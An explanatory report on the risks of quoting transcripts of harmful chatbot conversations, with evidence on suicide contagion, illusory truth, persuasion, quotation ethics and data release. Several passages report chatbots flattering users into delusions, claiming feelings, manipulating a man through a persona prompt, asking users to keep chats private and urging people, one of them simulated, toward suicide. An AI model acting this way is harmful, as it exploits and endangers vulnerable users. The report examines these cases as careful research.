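### Stories of coping and questions about suicide

Some stories about suicide seem to help their readers. The protective effect of stories in which someone gets through a suicidal crisis is called the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way out. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that randomly assigned people to either such a story or comparable material on another subject.

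The main analysis covered six trials and 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide. Those who received a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than the control group, by 0.22 standard deviations. At that difference, the average person who received the story had fewer such thoughts than about 59% of the control group. Because the trials assigned people at random, they are better evidence of cause than the population studies. However, they measured thoughts rather than deaths, followed people for four weeks at most, and found no clear effect on attitudes to seeking help.

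The stories in these trials had to describe suicidal thoughts without a near-fatal attempt, and include hope and recovery. Few transcripts of delusional spirals would meet those conditions, because a transcript may break off at the worst point, and it records the chatbot's replies to a crisis rather than how the user recovered. A participant's own account of recovering would be much closer to the stories in the trials.

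Ethics committees have long worried that asking research participants about suicide might give them the idea. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies that had asked about suicide or shown participants material related to it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly after exposure (by 0.13 standard deviations), and participants were somewhat less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour. The reduction in suicidal thoughts was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults.

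The fall in suicidal thoughts comes from comparing the same people before and after, so it may partly reflect distress that would have eased anyway. *What's the harm in asking?* used a stronger comparison, between people researchers had asked about suicide and people they had not. Across eight studies, it found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress, but it called for more good trials before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

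These results are more compatible with suicide contagion than they first appear. A question about suicide supplies no method and no person to imitate, and a researcher usually asks it where help is available. Discussing the topic therefore seems safe in itself, and the danger lies in how a text depicts suicide. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* adds that most laboratory studies used material of low to moderate intensity. A conversation in which a chatbot urged a real person towards death, and which ended in that death, is more intense than a questionnaire.

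How a reader comes to the text also matters. *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality* (Greaves, Katsampa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 713 people in the UK, most of whom had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm themselves or in their families. Thirty percent said that online content about suicide had contributed to suicidal thoughts or attempts, while 21% said it had prevented an attempt.

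People who stumbled on the content more often reported shock or distress, while those who looked for it more often felt understood. The most common reason for looking was to hear about other people's experiences. Many people first encountered the content in posts where users described their own suicidal feelings or attempts. Such posts are more like a transcript than newspaper reports are.

People who had attempted suicide were more likely to have sought out such material than people who had only thought about suicide, so the readers who find the text comforting include some of those at greatest risk. The survey can show that reactions differ widely, but it relied on volunteers' memories, and anyone currently suicidal was advised not to take part, so it cannot establish how many people the content harmed.

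### False claims that become familiar

A reader might also come to believe something in the transcript. People tend to rate a statement as more true when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed participants real fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate, both later in the same session and a week later. This happened even though participants generally found the headlines hard to believe, and even when a label said that fact-checkers contested the story. A researcher who prints a chatbot's false claim and calls it false might therefore make it slightly more believable.

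The illusory truth effect is small on average. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated it at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies with weak results that were probably missing. For news headlines, the estimate was 0.17.

When experimenters indicated during the first exposure that a statement was false, the effect reversed on average, and participants later rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. Feedback, phrases such as "it is unlikely that" and signs of an unreliable source all helped, while simple labels made no reliable difference. This comparison rests on few results (five for labels), and a label's wording may matter. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "disputed" did little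 to reduce the effect, but "false" eliminated it.

How participants read the statements also made a difference. Those who had to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it showed an effect of 0.10, compared with 0.47 for those who simply read. A peer reviewer checking a transcript for evidence of sycophancy reads somewhat like the first group, while someone scrolling past a screenshot from the same paper reads like the second.

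Repeating a claim probably makes readers more likely to believe it even when the wording changes. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repeating the gist of a statement raised belief at least as much as repeating it exactly. This matters for long excerpts because a chatbot in a delusional spiral tends to repeat the same few claims in slightly different words. Three pages of a transcript might expose a reader to one claim a dozen times.

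Many delusional claims are stranger than a fake headline, and this seems to give readers some protection, because repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more credible. Few readers will come to believe that the cosmos has chosen a particular stranger as its prophet, however often they read it. Repetition is more likely to make the claim that a chatbot is conscious more credible, because many people already consider it possible.

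Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested claims that are closer to delusional content. They had 296 American adults rate how interesting they found 36 false statements, half of them about conspiracies, and then rate the truth of those statements mixed with 36 new ones. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), new conspiracy statements averaged 2.83 and repeated ones 2.91. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were on the "false" side of the scale.

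A shift of 0.08 points is small compared with a delusion and may not affect what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, participants who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than participants who saw them once, but the two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated. For an ordinary reader, the realistic harm from familiarity is becoming slightly more willing to entertain a false idea.

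### Disturbing text as part of a job

Annotators and content moderators may spend months reading text that other people see once. The DSM's criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder include repeated or extreme exposure to distressing details of traumatic events, but exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only when it is part of the person's work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that the job had damaged their mental health. The settlement shows that the complaint was serious, but it is weak evidence that the work caused the harm.

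A delusional transcript is mostly praise and speculation, which is mild compared with the videos of violence and abuse that content moderators often have to watch. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, fewer than one in 2,500 messages were confirmed to be suicidal or violent.

But the work can concentrate that material. Somebody who labels a random sample will see mostly flattery, whereas two researchers checked every message from the 19 participants that was flagged as suicidal or violent, knowing that one participant had died. Annotators are more likely to be distressed than to adopt the users' beliefs, and their distress probably depends on how many hours they spend reading and which messages they receive. Someone who reads two sentences in a journal article has far less exposure.

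### Reading a message and holding a conversation

The main difference between a printed excerpt and the original conversation is that the reader of an excerpt gets no replies. Several experiments on political persuasion have tried to measure how much this matters. In one of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a language model. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message that one of the same models had written.

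The conversations were more persuasive than the written message. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further in conversation, and the newer GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further.

The same figures imply that the written message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the conversation's effect. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot's text is harmless once the conversation has ended.

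Not every experiment finds that conversation makes AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States. Neither messages the AI tailored to the recipient nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two teams used different countries and issues, which might explain the disagreement. If Argyle and colleagues are right, printed excerpts are slightly more worrying, because a reader would lose none of the persuasive effect by not taking part in the conversation.

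Neither result transfers directly to a delusional transcript. The messages in these experiments argued for ordinary political opinions, which people can shift by a few points without changing much else. They also addressed the person reading them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, even the participants who read a single message learned at the start that an advanced AI had written it for them. A published transcript addresses someone else and discusses that person's brother or physics theory. It usually appears within an analysis that explains what went wrong.

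A nine-minute conversation is also a poor model of a spiral that lasts for weeks. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that a spiral does its harm mostly through repeated replies fitted to the user. If so, the advantage of conversation over print is probably much larger in a spiral than the 41% or 52% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

### Whether the text itself has power

Some people believe that certain AI-generated texts can affect readers on their own. The best-known discussion of this is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post Adele Lopez published in September 2025 after looking through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez described chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened and kept talking about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Their users posted the characters' poems and manifestos, set up forums for them and shared prompts that could produce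 similar characters elsewhere.

Lopez compared this to parasitism. The characters reinforced their users' false beliefs, and the users then spread texts that produced more such characters. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and some of the relationships seemed harmless or even good for the user. The users came from many different backgrounds, but the strongest predictors of involvement seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism.

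One commenter objected that the post examined the texts closely but hardly mentioned what their readers believed about them. The commenter found the texts "intensely, repulsively boring" as fiction or poetry and could not imagine wanting more of them for their own sake. On this view, the readers' behaviour makes sense if they believe the texts are messages from new minds in distress, because anyone who believed that would find them fascinating and might well pass them on. Ignoring that belief would be like describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that copies itself through human hosts, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

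Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that texts that claim sentience and demand rights may spread better than other texts, whether or not the claims are true, and that one can describe how they spread without deciding whether the claims are true. The first commenter answered that such a description still needs to explain why people pass on these texts and not others, and that the explanation will involve people's psychology.

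Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, but thought the chatbot had also inflated their sense of their own importance. Lopez also thought that a host's willingness did not make the relationship any less parasitic, since an ant infected by a parasitic fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling.

The dispute affects how risky it is to quote the transcript. If the words themselves are harmful, every quotation puts every reader at some risk. If the harm comes instead from a belief about who is speaking, quoting mainly endangers readers who already hold that belief or are close to it.

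Lopez's evidence doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct. The accounts Lopez examined don't include people who read a manifesto and were unmoved, so nobody knows what share of readers the texts affected. The users Lopez found had also been talking to chatbots, often at great length. Where transcripts were available, the user had often begun by pasting in a persona prompt they had found, and when Lopez tried a few of these prompts, about half worked. The text itself seems to have mattered mostly as a way to start a conversation with a chatbot.

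Experiments on the source of a message give a partial answer. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a language model argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 10 points on average, and what participants were told about the speaker made no difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which also compared human and AI labels, concludes that the chatbots succeeded despite the AI label.

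These results count against the idea that people defer to anything an AI tells them. They do not refute the commenter, because a factual argument can persuade people no matter who makes it. A mystical manifesto contains few facts to weigh, and its central claim is that an awakened mind wrote it. Little else in it could persuade readers who reject that claim. A good test would present the same manifesto to some readers as the work of a novelist and to others as a message from an AI, and compare their reactions.

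For now, the commenter's explanation seems better because it accounts for why the same text can captivate one reader and bore another, which the idea of potent words does not. But Lopez's observations still matter for anyone publishing transcripts. The belief that a chatbot is a hidden mind is no longer rare, and even a text that isn't powerful can do harm if it leads a reader who believes this to start a conversation with one.

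### How the risk varies with content, reader and amount

The ratings below are judgements based on this indirect evidence. They rank the kinds of content against each other, but nobody has the data to turn them into probabilities.

| Content of the excerpt | Risk to most readers | Risk to the most vulnerable readers | What a longer excerpt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a suicide method | Low | High for people with suicidal thoughts | Little, since one mention may be enough |
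| Encouragement of suicide, without a method | Low, apart from distress | Moderate for people with suicidal thoughts | More distress and more to identify with |
| Claims that an AI is conscious or has chosen the user | Very low | Moderate for people with psychosis or a similar history with a chatbot | Repetition of the same claims |
| Supposed scientific discoveries | Very low | Low for people absorbed in a similar theory | Repetition, and a pattern to imitate |
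| Flattery and reassurance | Negligible | Low for people who depend on a chatbot | Little, since the praise is for someone else |

The first rating is the best supported, because it rests on data about deaths in whole populations and on information that has the same effect in any text. The second draws on the same research but involves more guesswork, since no study of suicide reporting examined cases where a machine had encouraged the person who died.

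The rating for claims of consciousness is the least certain, and the rating of moderate risk to vulnerable readers is based mostly on what clinicians know about psychosis. A reader who already finds coded messages in online media, like the patient whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas described, may think a printed transcript is addressed to them and lose the distance that protects other readers. Researchers know almost nothing about how often this happens.

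Shortening an excerpt reduces some of these risks more than others. A brief quotation is less likely to make a false claim familiar, spares readers most of the distress and shows less of the pattern that a user might imitate. Some risk remains, since a single headline is enough to make a claim somewhat familiar and 200 words can shift a political opinion. Shortening helps least with a suicide method, which may take only a few words to convey.

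## Telling academic quotation from ordinary quotation

Excerpts of the same length can affect readers differently, depending on what the writer does with them. A newspaper might print a chatbot's most ecstatic reply as a headline, while a psychiatrist prints the same reply to show when the chatbot first claimed to have feelings. Both quote the reply without claiming that it is true. An older distinction from the philosophy of language explains part of the difference.

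### Use and mention

In "Rain is wet", the writer uses the word "rain" to talk about the weather. In "'Rain' has four letters", the writer mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The second sentence makes sense only as a remark about language, because weather has no letters.

Whole sentences can also be either used or mentioned. When a chatbot tells its user "you were chosen", it is using the sentence to make a claim about the user. A researcher who quotes the chatbot is mentioning the sentence to make a claim about the chatbot.

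Quotation marks usually show that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them, but italics or a phrase such as "the claim that" can show this too. A writer can also do both at once. In "The chatbot offered her 'a sacred path'", the quoted words are the chatbot's but also complete the writer's own sentence.

The distinction separates the researcher from the chatbot. It doesn't separate the psychiatrist from the newspaper, because both of them only mention the reply.

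### Five questions for a reviewer

Ordinary quotation repeats a passage for what it says or for its effect. A wedding speaker quotes a poem because it expresses a thought well, and a newspaper quotes an AI's ecstatic reply because it is startling. Academic quotation presents a passage for study, with its source, an analysis, and only as much text as is needed to support the claim. Whether a quotation is academic in this sense depends on how the passage is presented, not on whether a journalist or a professor quotes it.

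These are working definitions, and the line between them is less settled than the one between use and mention. Some of the closest guidance comes from natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, advise authors to justify their harmful examples, print as few as possible and identify where each came from if privacy allows. Even a casual observer should be able to see that the authors did not write the example. They offer this as good practice and do not define a separate kind of quotation, but a reviewer can turn such advice into questions about each passage:

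1. Does it support a claim that the paper states? The reviewer should be able to point to the sentence. If every claim would be just as well supported without the quotation, it is decoration.
2. Is it the shortest passage that supports the claim? One sentence can show that a chatbot professed love. Showing that its tone changed over a week takes at least two passages from different days.
3. Does the paper give the source? For a transcript, this means the model, the date, the position in the conversation and what the user had just written, as far as privacy allows.
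4. Does analysis accompany the passage? It should pick out particular words and explain what they do. Calling a reply "chilling" is not analysis.
5. Would a paraphrase serve as well? It usually would if the claim concerns what the chatbot advised, and usually would not if the claim concerns how the chatbot put it.

Asking whether a paraphrase would be enough will probably remove the most text. A paper can report that a chatbot advised someone to stop their medication without quoting the chatbot, but to argue that the chatbot's flattery became more intimate, it has to quote some of the flattery.

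Reviewers can also ask researchers to quote too little. Kirk and colleagues invent a reviewer who finds the examples in a hate speech paper uncomfortable and calls them "distracting and useless". Discomfort is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that a quotation is unnecessary. Uselessness would be a good objection, and the reviewer could show it by naming the claim that holds without the example.

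A passage that passes all five tests is useful, but it may not be safe to publish. For example, a paper on whether chatbots describe suicide methods accurately might make a precise claim that only the chatbot's exact instructions could support, but the paper should still leave those instructions out.

### Whether quotation makes a passage safe

One argument would make most of this caution unnecessary. The argument is that a false or manipulative sentence does its harm when somebody presents it as true, as advice or as an order. Somebody who quotes the sentence is not presenting it in any of these ways, so the quotation cannot do that harm, however bad the original was.

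Much of this is right. Some of the worst replies in transcripts of delusional conversations do harm by urging the user to act, but when a researcher quotes one, nobody is urging the reader to act. Courts rely on the same principle when they let a witness repeat a threat in testimony without treating the witness as making it.

The argument fails when a sentence's effect does not depend on anyone putting it forward. Slurs are the most closely studied example. In *Slurring Words* (2013), the philosophers Anderson and Lepore observed that a slur can offend even inside quotation marks, in a sentence that only explains what it means. They reasoned that if the offence came from the word's meaning, quotation should cancel it. They concluded that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that quoting one still breaks the prohibition.

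Other philosophers accept the observation but explain it differently. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) argues that quotation directs attention away from a word's meaning without removing it. For example, the sentence "'Chernobyl' has nine letters" is about spelling, but most readers will still think of the reactor.

The same paper separates affective offence, which is an emotional reaction, from moral offence. Any appearance of a slur can cause affective offence. Quoting a person who used a slur can also cause moral offence, because that person really used it. Similarly, a reader of a transcript might be upset by a quoted reply and also angry that a company's product wrote it to someone in a crisis. Only the distress counts against quoting the reply, since the anger is a reasonable response to what happened.

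Lepore has since changed his explanation. *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (Royal Institute of Philosophy, 2022), the notice of a lecture he gave, attributes the offence to bad associations that a particular sound or spelling triggers. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, summarise a book-length treatment of slurs and note that merely producing one is often taboo. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that the sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as that particular word. If the spelling itself causes the offence, replacing some letters with asterisks should help a good deal, but if recognition causes it, asterisks will help only when readers can no longer tell which word it is.

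Experiments suggest that quoting offensive words weakens their effect without removing it. *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian slurs and insults in plain statements, direct quotation, indirect speech and sentences with only the offensive word in quotation marks. Every form of reporting made the words seem less offensive, but none made them inoffensive. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) had found the same for indirect speech. The researchers took that result as evidence against the prohibition theory, presumably because someone who reports a banned word has still said it.

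The 2023 experiment also gives a reason to paraphrase carefully. People found slurs, but not insults, more offensive in indirect speech than in direct quotation. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur. A paraphrase of a chatbot can lose that distance too. For example, "The chatbot revealed that he had a mission" implies that the mission is real, while "The chatbot claimed that he had a mission" does not.

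Slurs are unusual because a single word can produce the whole effect. A chatbot's flattery contains no taboo word, so the findings about offence do not transfer to it directly. But some of a transcript's risks also remain when it is quoted, because repetition can still make a claim familiar, and readers can still use a suicide method or persona prompt.

A narrower version of the argument seems correct: quotation removes the harms that depend on addressing the reader and weakens some others, but it doesn't reduce the harm from usable information. This version applies to much of a typical delusional transcript.

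The analysis protects only those who read it. Many people skim papers, and an indented block of strange text attracts the eye. The people who skip the analysis are also unlikely to be a random sample. Somebody who already believes that chatbots are hidden minds is likely to go straight to the chatbot's words and skip the psychiatrist's analysis.

Writers can make a quotation harder to separate from their commentary by quoting only a few words and judging them in the same sentence. A reader can easily read a half-page block and skip the paragraph after it, but can hardly take in four quoted words without the judgement beside them. Correcting a false claim when readers first meet it also worked in the experiments that Ye and colleagues combined. Neither method will stop a determined believer, but that reader can get new text written for them by a chatbot, so the printed excerpt probably adds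 little to their risk.

A reader can also photograph a quotation and post it without the rest of the paper. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may then mistake it for the authors' own view. The excerpt might even seem more authoritative because it appeared in a medical journal.

Quoting a passage from a public forum adds only a little to its circulation. Most transcripts are private, though, so the paper may be the only place where a stranger could find the text. Before printing a passage, the researcher should imagine a stranger reading it without the rest of the paper. If it would be dangerous on its own, only the surrounding discussion makes it safe, and anyone can remove that discussion, so the researcher should shorten or paraphrase the passage. When only a long passage can support the claim, cutting it weakens the evidence, and the researcher may need to release it in some way other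 than print.

### One message, four treatments

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she arranges her spice jars by how often she uses them. The chatbot replies: "Most people only store their spices. You have listened to them. This is more than a shelf. It is a new language of cooking, and I am honoured to be the first to read it." This message is invented and harmless, but it shares several features with chatbot replies in delusional transcripts.

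Someone might paste an AI-generated message into a forum without comment. Readers then can't tell who wrote it or what it was answering. The message is still warm, and "you" now seems to address whoever is reading. This is merely funny if the message is about spices, but a lonely reader might take a message about a sacred mission personally.

A magazine might quote a chatbot's message for drama: "'You have listened to them,' the machine whispered. She did not sleep that night." Readers learn that a chatbot wrote the words and that the user had a bad night. But the whisper is invented, and putting the two sentences together suggests that the message kept her awake, which no chat log could establish. The writer has cut most of the message but added suspense and presented the remaining words as powerful, which may lead some readers to look for more. The quotation is only five words long, so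 brevity alone does not make a quotation academic.

A researcher could instead write that the chatbot called a way of storing spices "a new language of cooking" and said it was "honoured" to read about it. The first phrase presents a household habit as a discovery, and the second implies that the chatbot has feelings. The user had suggested neither. Readers can check this interpretation against the quoted words and disagree with it, perhaps because they think "honoured" is merely polite. Without the word "you", the message also no longer seems addressed to them. The two phrases might still become familiar, and an attentive reader could learn something about how such flattery works.

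The researcher could also paraphrase, writing that the chatbot praised the spice rack extravagantly and implied that it felt moved. This leaves almost nothing that could affect anyone, but readers have to trust the researcher's judgement that the praise was extravagant. They have some reason not to, because human raters in the study by Moore and colleagues barely agreed on which messages ascribed grand significance to a user's ideas. A paper that relies on such a judgement should quote and analyse at least one example, and it can paraphrase most of the others.

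### New Zealand's ban on a manifesto

New Zealand has had to make a similar distinction in law. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, minutes after distributing a 74-page manifesto online. Eight days later the Classification Office, the country's censor, declared the manifesto "objectionable", which made possessing or distributing it an offence. The office explained in *The Great Replacement Classification Decision* that the text was unlikely to persuade or harm most adult readers, but that even a few vulnerable people acting on it would put everyone at risk.

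The decision cites an earlier court ruling that, under New Zealand law, a description of a prohibited activity promotes it only if something about the manner of the description has that effect. The office therefore told the media in its *Christchurch attacks classification information* (2019) that printing excerpts might not in itself break the law, though ethical considerations would still apply.

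The decision quotes the manifesto about a dozen times. Most of the quotations follow a statement that their wording supports, such as that the writer wanted to attract followers. The office paraphrased details that an attacker could use. It reported that the manifesto referred to explosives and identified possible targets, but did not print the references or the names. A strict reviewer might still have cut a few of the quotations.

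Researchers, journalists and others with a legitimate interest could apply for an exemption to hold the full text. The Classification Office's *Official Information Act request* (2022) lists every exemption the office granted between January 2017 and early February 2022, for films and books as well as terrorist material. The office granted 63 and declined two. Forty-seven of the 63 covered the manifesto, including 27 for academic research and six for media reporting. Most of the rest were for court cases, books, documentaries and professional work.

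Exemptions usually required secure storage, no sharing and deletion by a set date. A few also set conditions on quotation. One researcher had to keep any notes and quotations in a password-protected folder, and one news organisation needed two senior managers to approve any reference to the text.

Some lawyers thought the ban too broad. In *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons*, Price (2019) reports the barrister Graeme Edgeler's view that journalists who answer to a recognised complaints body should not have had to apply. The office had considered a general exception for researchers, analysts and journalists, but rejected it as likely to create uncertainty and inconsistent with how it treated similar terrorist material. Price thought the law left no choice, because it automatically bans anything that promotes extreme violence. If it did leave a choice, he was inclined to agree with Edgeler.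 The small number of refusals suggests that the requirement rarely stopped people who applied, but it leaves out anyone who never applied.

The Christchurch manifesto is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot transcript is. Its writer meant it to inspire attacks, and the Chief Censor said in August 2019 that later attackers had reportedly cited it. When the office banned the writings of a gunman in Buffalo, New York, it pointed to his reference to the Christchurch terrorist as evidence that such texts radicalise people, according to *Buffalo mass shooting livestream and 'manifesto' permanently banned*. The evidence that chatbot transcripts harm their readers is much weaker.

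The legal distinction also differs from the one between ordinary and academic quotation. An exemption covers access to the whole document and depends on the applicant's purpose. It does not guarantee that the applicant will quote well, and a journalist with an exemption could still choose the most frightening sentence for a headline.

### When language models mistake mention for use

Online platforms rely on software to find harmful posts, so that software also has to tell use from mention. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hateful or false claims and often repeat them. For example, one person calls the Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and another repeats the phrase to explain why it is wrong. Informal posts often lack quotation marks, so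 the model has to tell use from mention by the rest of the sentence.

The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether each post used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation, treating people who rejected a claim as if they were making it. It made the opposite mistake in only about 4% of cases.

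In a second task, the researchers asked GPT-4 to detect harmful posts. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. Prompts that taught the models the distinction between mention and use reduced the mistakes, which suggests that the confusion caused some of them. Some replies may also be harder to understand, which would produce both errors.

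GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have replaced it several times since, so these error rates do not describe current models. This type of error is still worth checking for, because a filter that makes it could block a paper on AI delusions for quoting the replies the paper criticises.

Mistaking quotation for endorsement could distort the research when a language model labels the transcripts. A user who pastes in a chatbot's earlier claim and asks whether it is really true has quoted the claim without endorsing it, but a model that misses this distinction would record that the user believes it. Researchers can look for this error by manually checking a sample of messages that contain pasted text.

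## Learning from what earlier studies released and withheld

Researchers who study harmful chatbot conversations have differed widely in what they publish. Some printed a few phrases from each transcript, others put whole conversations online, and one team published nothing.

### Phrases and summaries from 19 real users

In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues briefly summarized what happened to each of the 19 participants, usually with one or two short quotations. They quoted about twenty more passages to illustrate particular kinds of message, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They also released their codebook, the software that applies it and the resulting message labels. They withheld the full transcripts to protect participants' anonymity.

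With this material, another team can recount the labels or apply the codebook to its own transcripts. But it can't judge whether a particular label was right without reading the message. This matters because human raters rejected many of the test messages that the software had flagged. Anyone who doubts the figures on grand significance, for example, has to rely on the original team's checks.

Quoting only briefly also reduced some risks that the team did not mention when explaining that choice. The paper prints only eight words of the message that one participant used to preserve a chatbot's personality. They convey its tone but are probably too few to work as a persona prompt. The summary of the participant who died quotes their declaration of love for the chatbot and does not mention a method of suicide.

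### Controlled access to longer excerpts

DelusionEval, the test in which other chatbots answer messages from real conversations, required much more text. Moore and colleagues cut the transcripts into "windows" of up to 20 messages. These windows average about 2,600 words.

Software first replaced names and other identifiers with invented ones. Eight team members then read the candidate windows and removed what the software had missed. The 20-message limit kept this work manageable. The team withheld longer stretches because it judged that it could not reliably remove identifying details from them.

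Without the longer stretches, outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment behind one of the study's most important results, the effect of a longer history on the chatbot's replies. Removing identifiers may also have affected the test, because the software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and could reveal to a model that someone is testing it.

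The paper's list of limitations says that the evaluation data are not available, but its ethics statement says that a reviewed subset is available under an agreement. The dataset's web page confirms the ethics statement and lists 725 windows, compared with 677 in the paper. The released data have two extra labels, for validating suicidal and violent feelings, which probably explain the difference.

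Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) prohibits researchers from trying to identify participants, linking the data to other sources in ways that could identify someone, or passing the files on. Everyone with access must have training in protecting human subjects. The agreement also prohibits using the data to train, improve or benchmark systems intended to encourage delusions, self-harm or violence.

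The agreement's section on publication is narrower. It prohibits excerpts that materially increase the risk of identifying someone but sets no condition about their effect on readers, so a deeply disturbing excerpt that identified nobody would comply. The agreement also limits use to non-commercial research, which may exclude a company that wants to test its own chatbot before release. The company could still run the team's public code on other transcripts.

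### Simulated users

A researcher can avoid most of these privacy problems by having a language model play the user. According to Wong in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, a team at MIT used simulation for another reason, its lack of privileged access to AI companies' data.

Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) tested 11 models in conversations with nine characters whose delusions grew over 12 messages. Grok-4 played the characters and graded the replies. Hua published the characters, the instructions and the full transcripts. He encouraged readers to read the excerpts because he thought they probably captured the worrying behaviour better than his scores did. In one excerpt, DeepSeek-v3 urges a simulated user to jump off a peak.

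Because the transcripts were public, readers could find a weakness in the method that a table of scores would not have revealed. One commenter noticed that the simulated users wrote several sentences at a time with perfect spelling, whereas real users in such conversations often just typed "yes" or "okay". The commenter predicted that more realistic users would widen the gap between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini models. Others replied that they wrote to chatbots in paragraphs.

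The comments also suggest who reads such material. One person considered looking up real transcripts to settle the question about message length, but felt too vulnerable to their effects at the time and asked someone else to do it. Another had recently experienced what they called AI psychosis and still felt strongly that something profound had happened. Neither comment shows that the post harmed anyone, but the second confirms that some people with recent delusions read research on the subject, and this post's full transcripts were one click away.

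Psychosis-bench, another test with simulated conversations, has 16 scenarios that roughly follow press reports. Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, reports that Josh Au Yeung, one of its creators, shared the code so that AI developers could use it. Au Yeung's own company was already applying it to its chatbot. He acknowledged that some companies might game such tests. Openness makes this easier, because a developer who knows all 16 scenarios can train a model to handle them well without making it safer in general.

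*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of psychosis, suicide and other harms. The MIT team used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and to write the users' messages. The paper lists all 18 cases, gives the instructions for grading replies and prints some simulated messages, including five that follow a young child's growing dependence on a chatbot. It generally describes dangerous advice without repeating it. For instance, it reports that chatbots gave extreme dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but leaves out the calorie figures.

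A simulated scenario can still contain details from a real person's case. In one scenario, a 16-year-old girl believes that a company has killed her chatbot companion. The scenario is based on the case of a 35-year-old man in Florida, and the companion has the same name as in that case. The paper cites the case openly, so the name reveals nothing new. If researchers had promised to conceal their sources, the same oversight could identify someone.

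The main drawback of simulation is that it is less realistic. A member of the MIT team with training in psychology checked a random sample of conversations for plausibility, but a plausible message may still differ from what a person in crisis would write. Pat Pataranutaporn, another member, described the work to Wong as a first step in the absence of better data. Other researchers can inspect nearly everything in an open simulation, but they learn less about real users from it.

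### Lopez's case study

In October 2025, a month after describing "awakened" chatbot characters, Adele Lopez published a detailed study of one real transcript. Lopez found the transcript, a man's conversation with ChatGPT, because he had promoted it online. The conversation began on 1 July 2025, and the model was very likely GPT-4o.

Lopez had found no other transcript of this kind that covered the conversation from its start, contained manipulation beyond flattery and showed how the user's thinking changed. She suggested that such records are rare because the process is often gradual, people don't like to share chats in which they were vulnerable, and the chatbot may ask them not to.

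The man began with a 24-word persona prompt. When he asked what the chatbot knew about him, it made the kind of vague guesses fortune tellers use to seem perceptive. It then turned a childhood memory into a myth and claimed to find a series of lost parts of him, each with its own story and ritual. He vowed never to abandon one of them.

The later parts were darker because their stated purpose was to change him. He accepted magical thinking as a gift, and then a new identity as someone who acts in the world. He then started a project to produce similar characters in other chatbots, with a code repository, a video and a fundraising page that raised no money.

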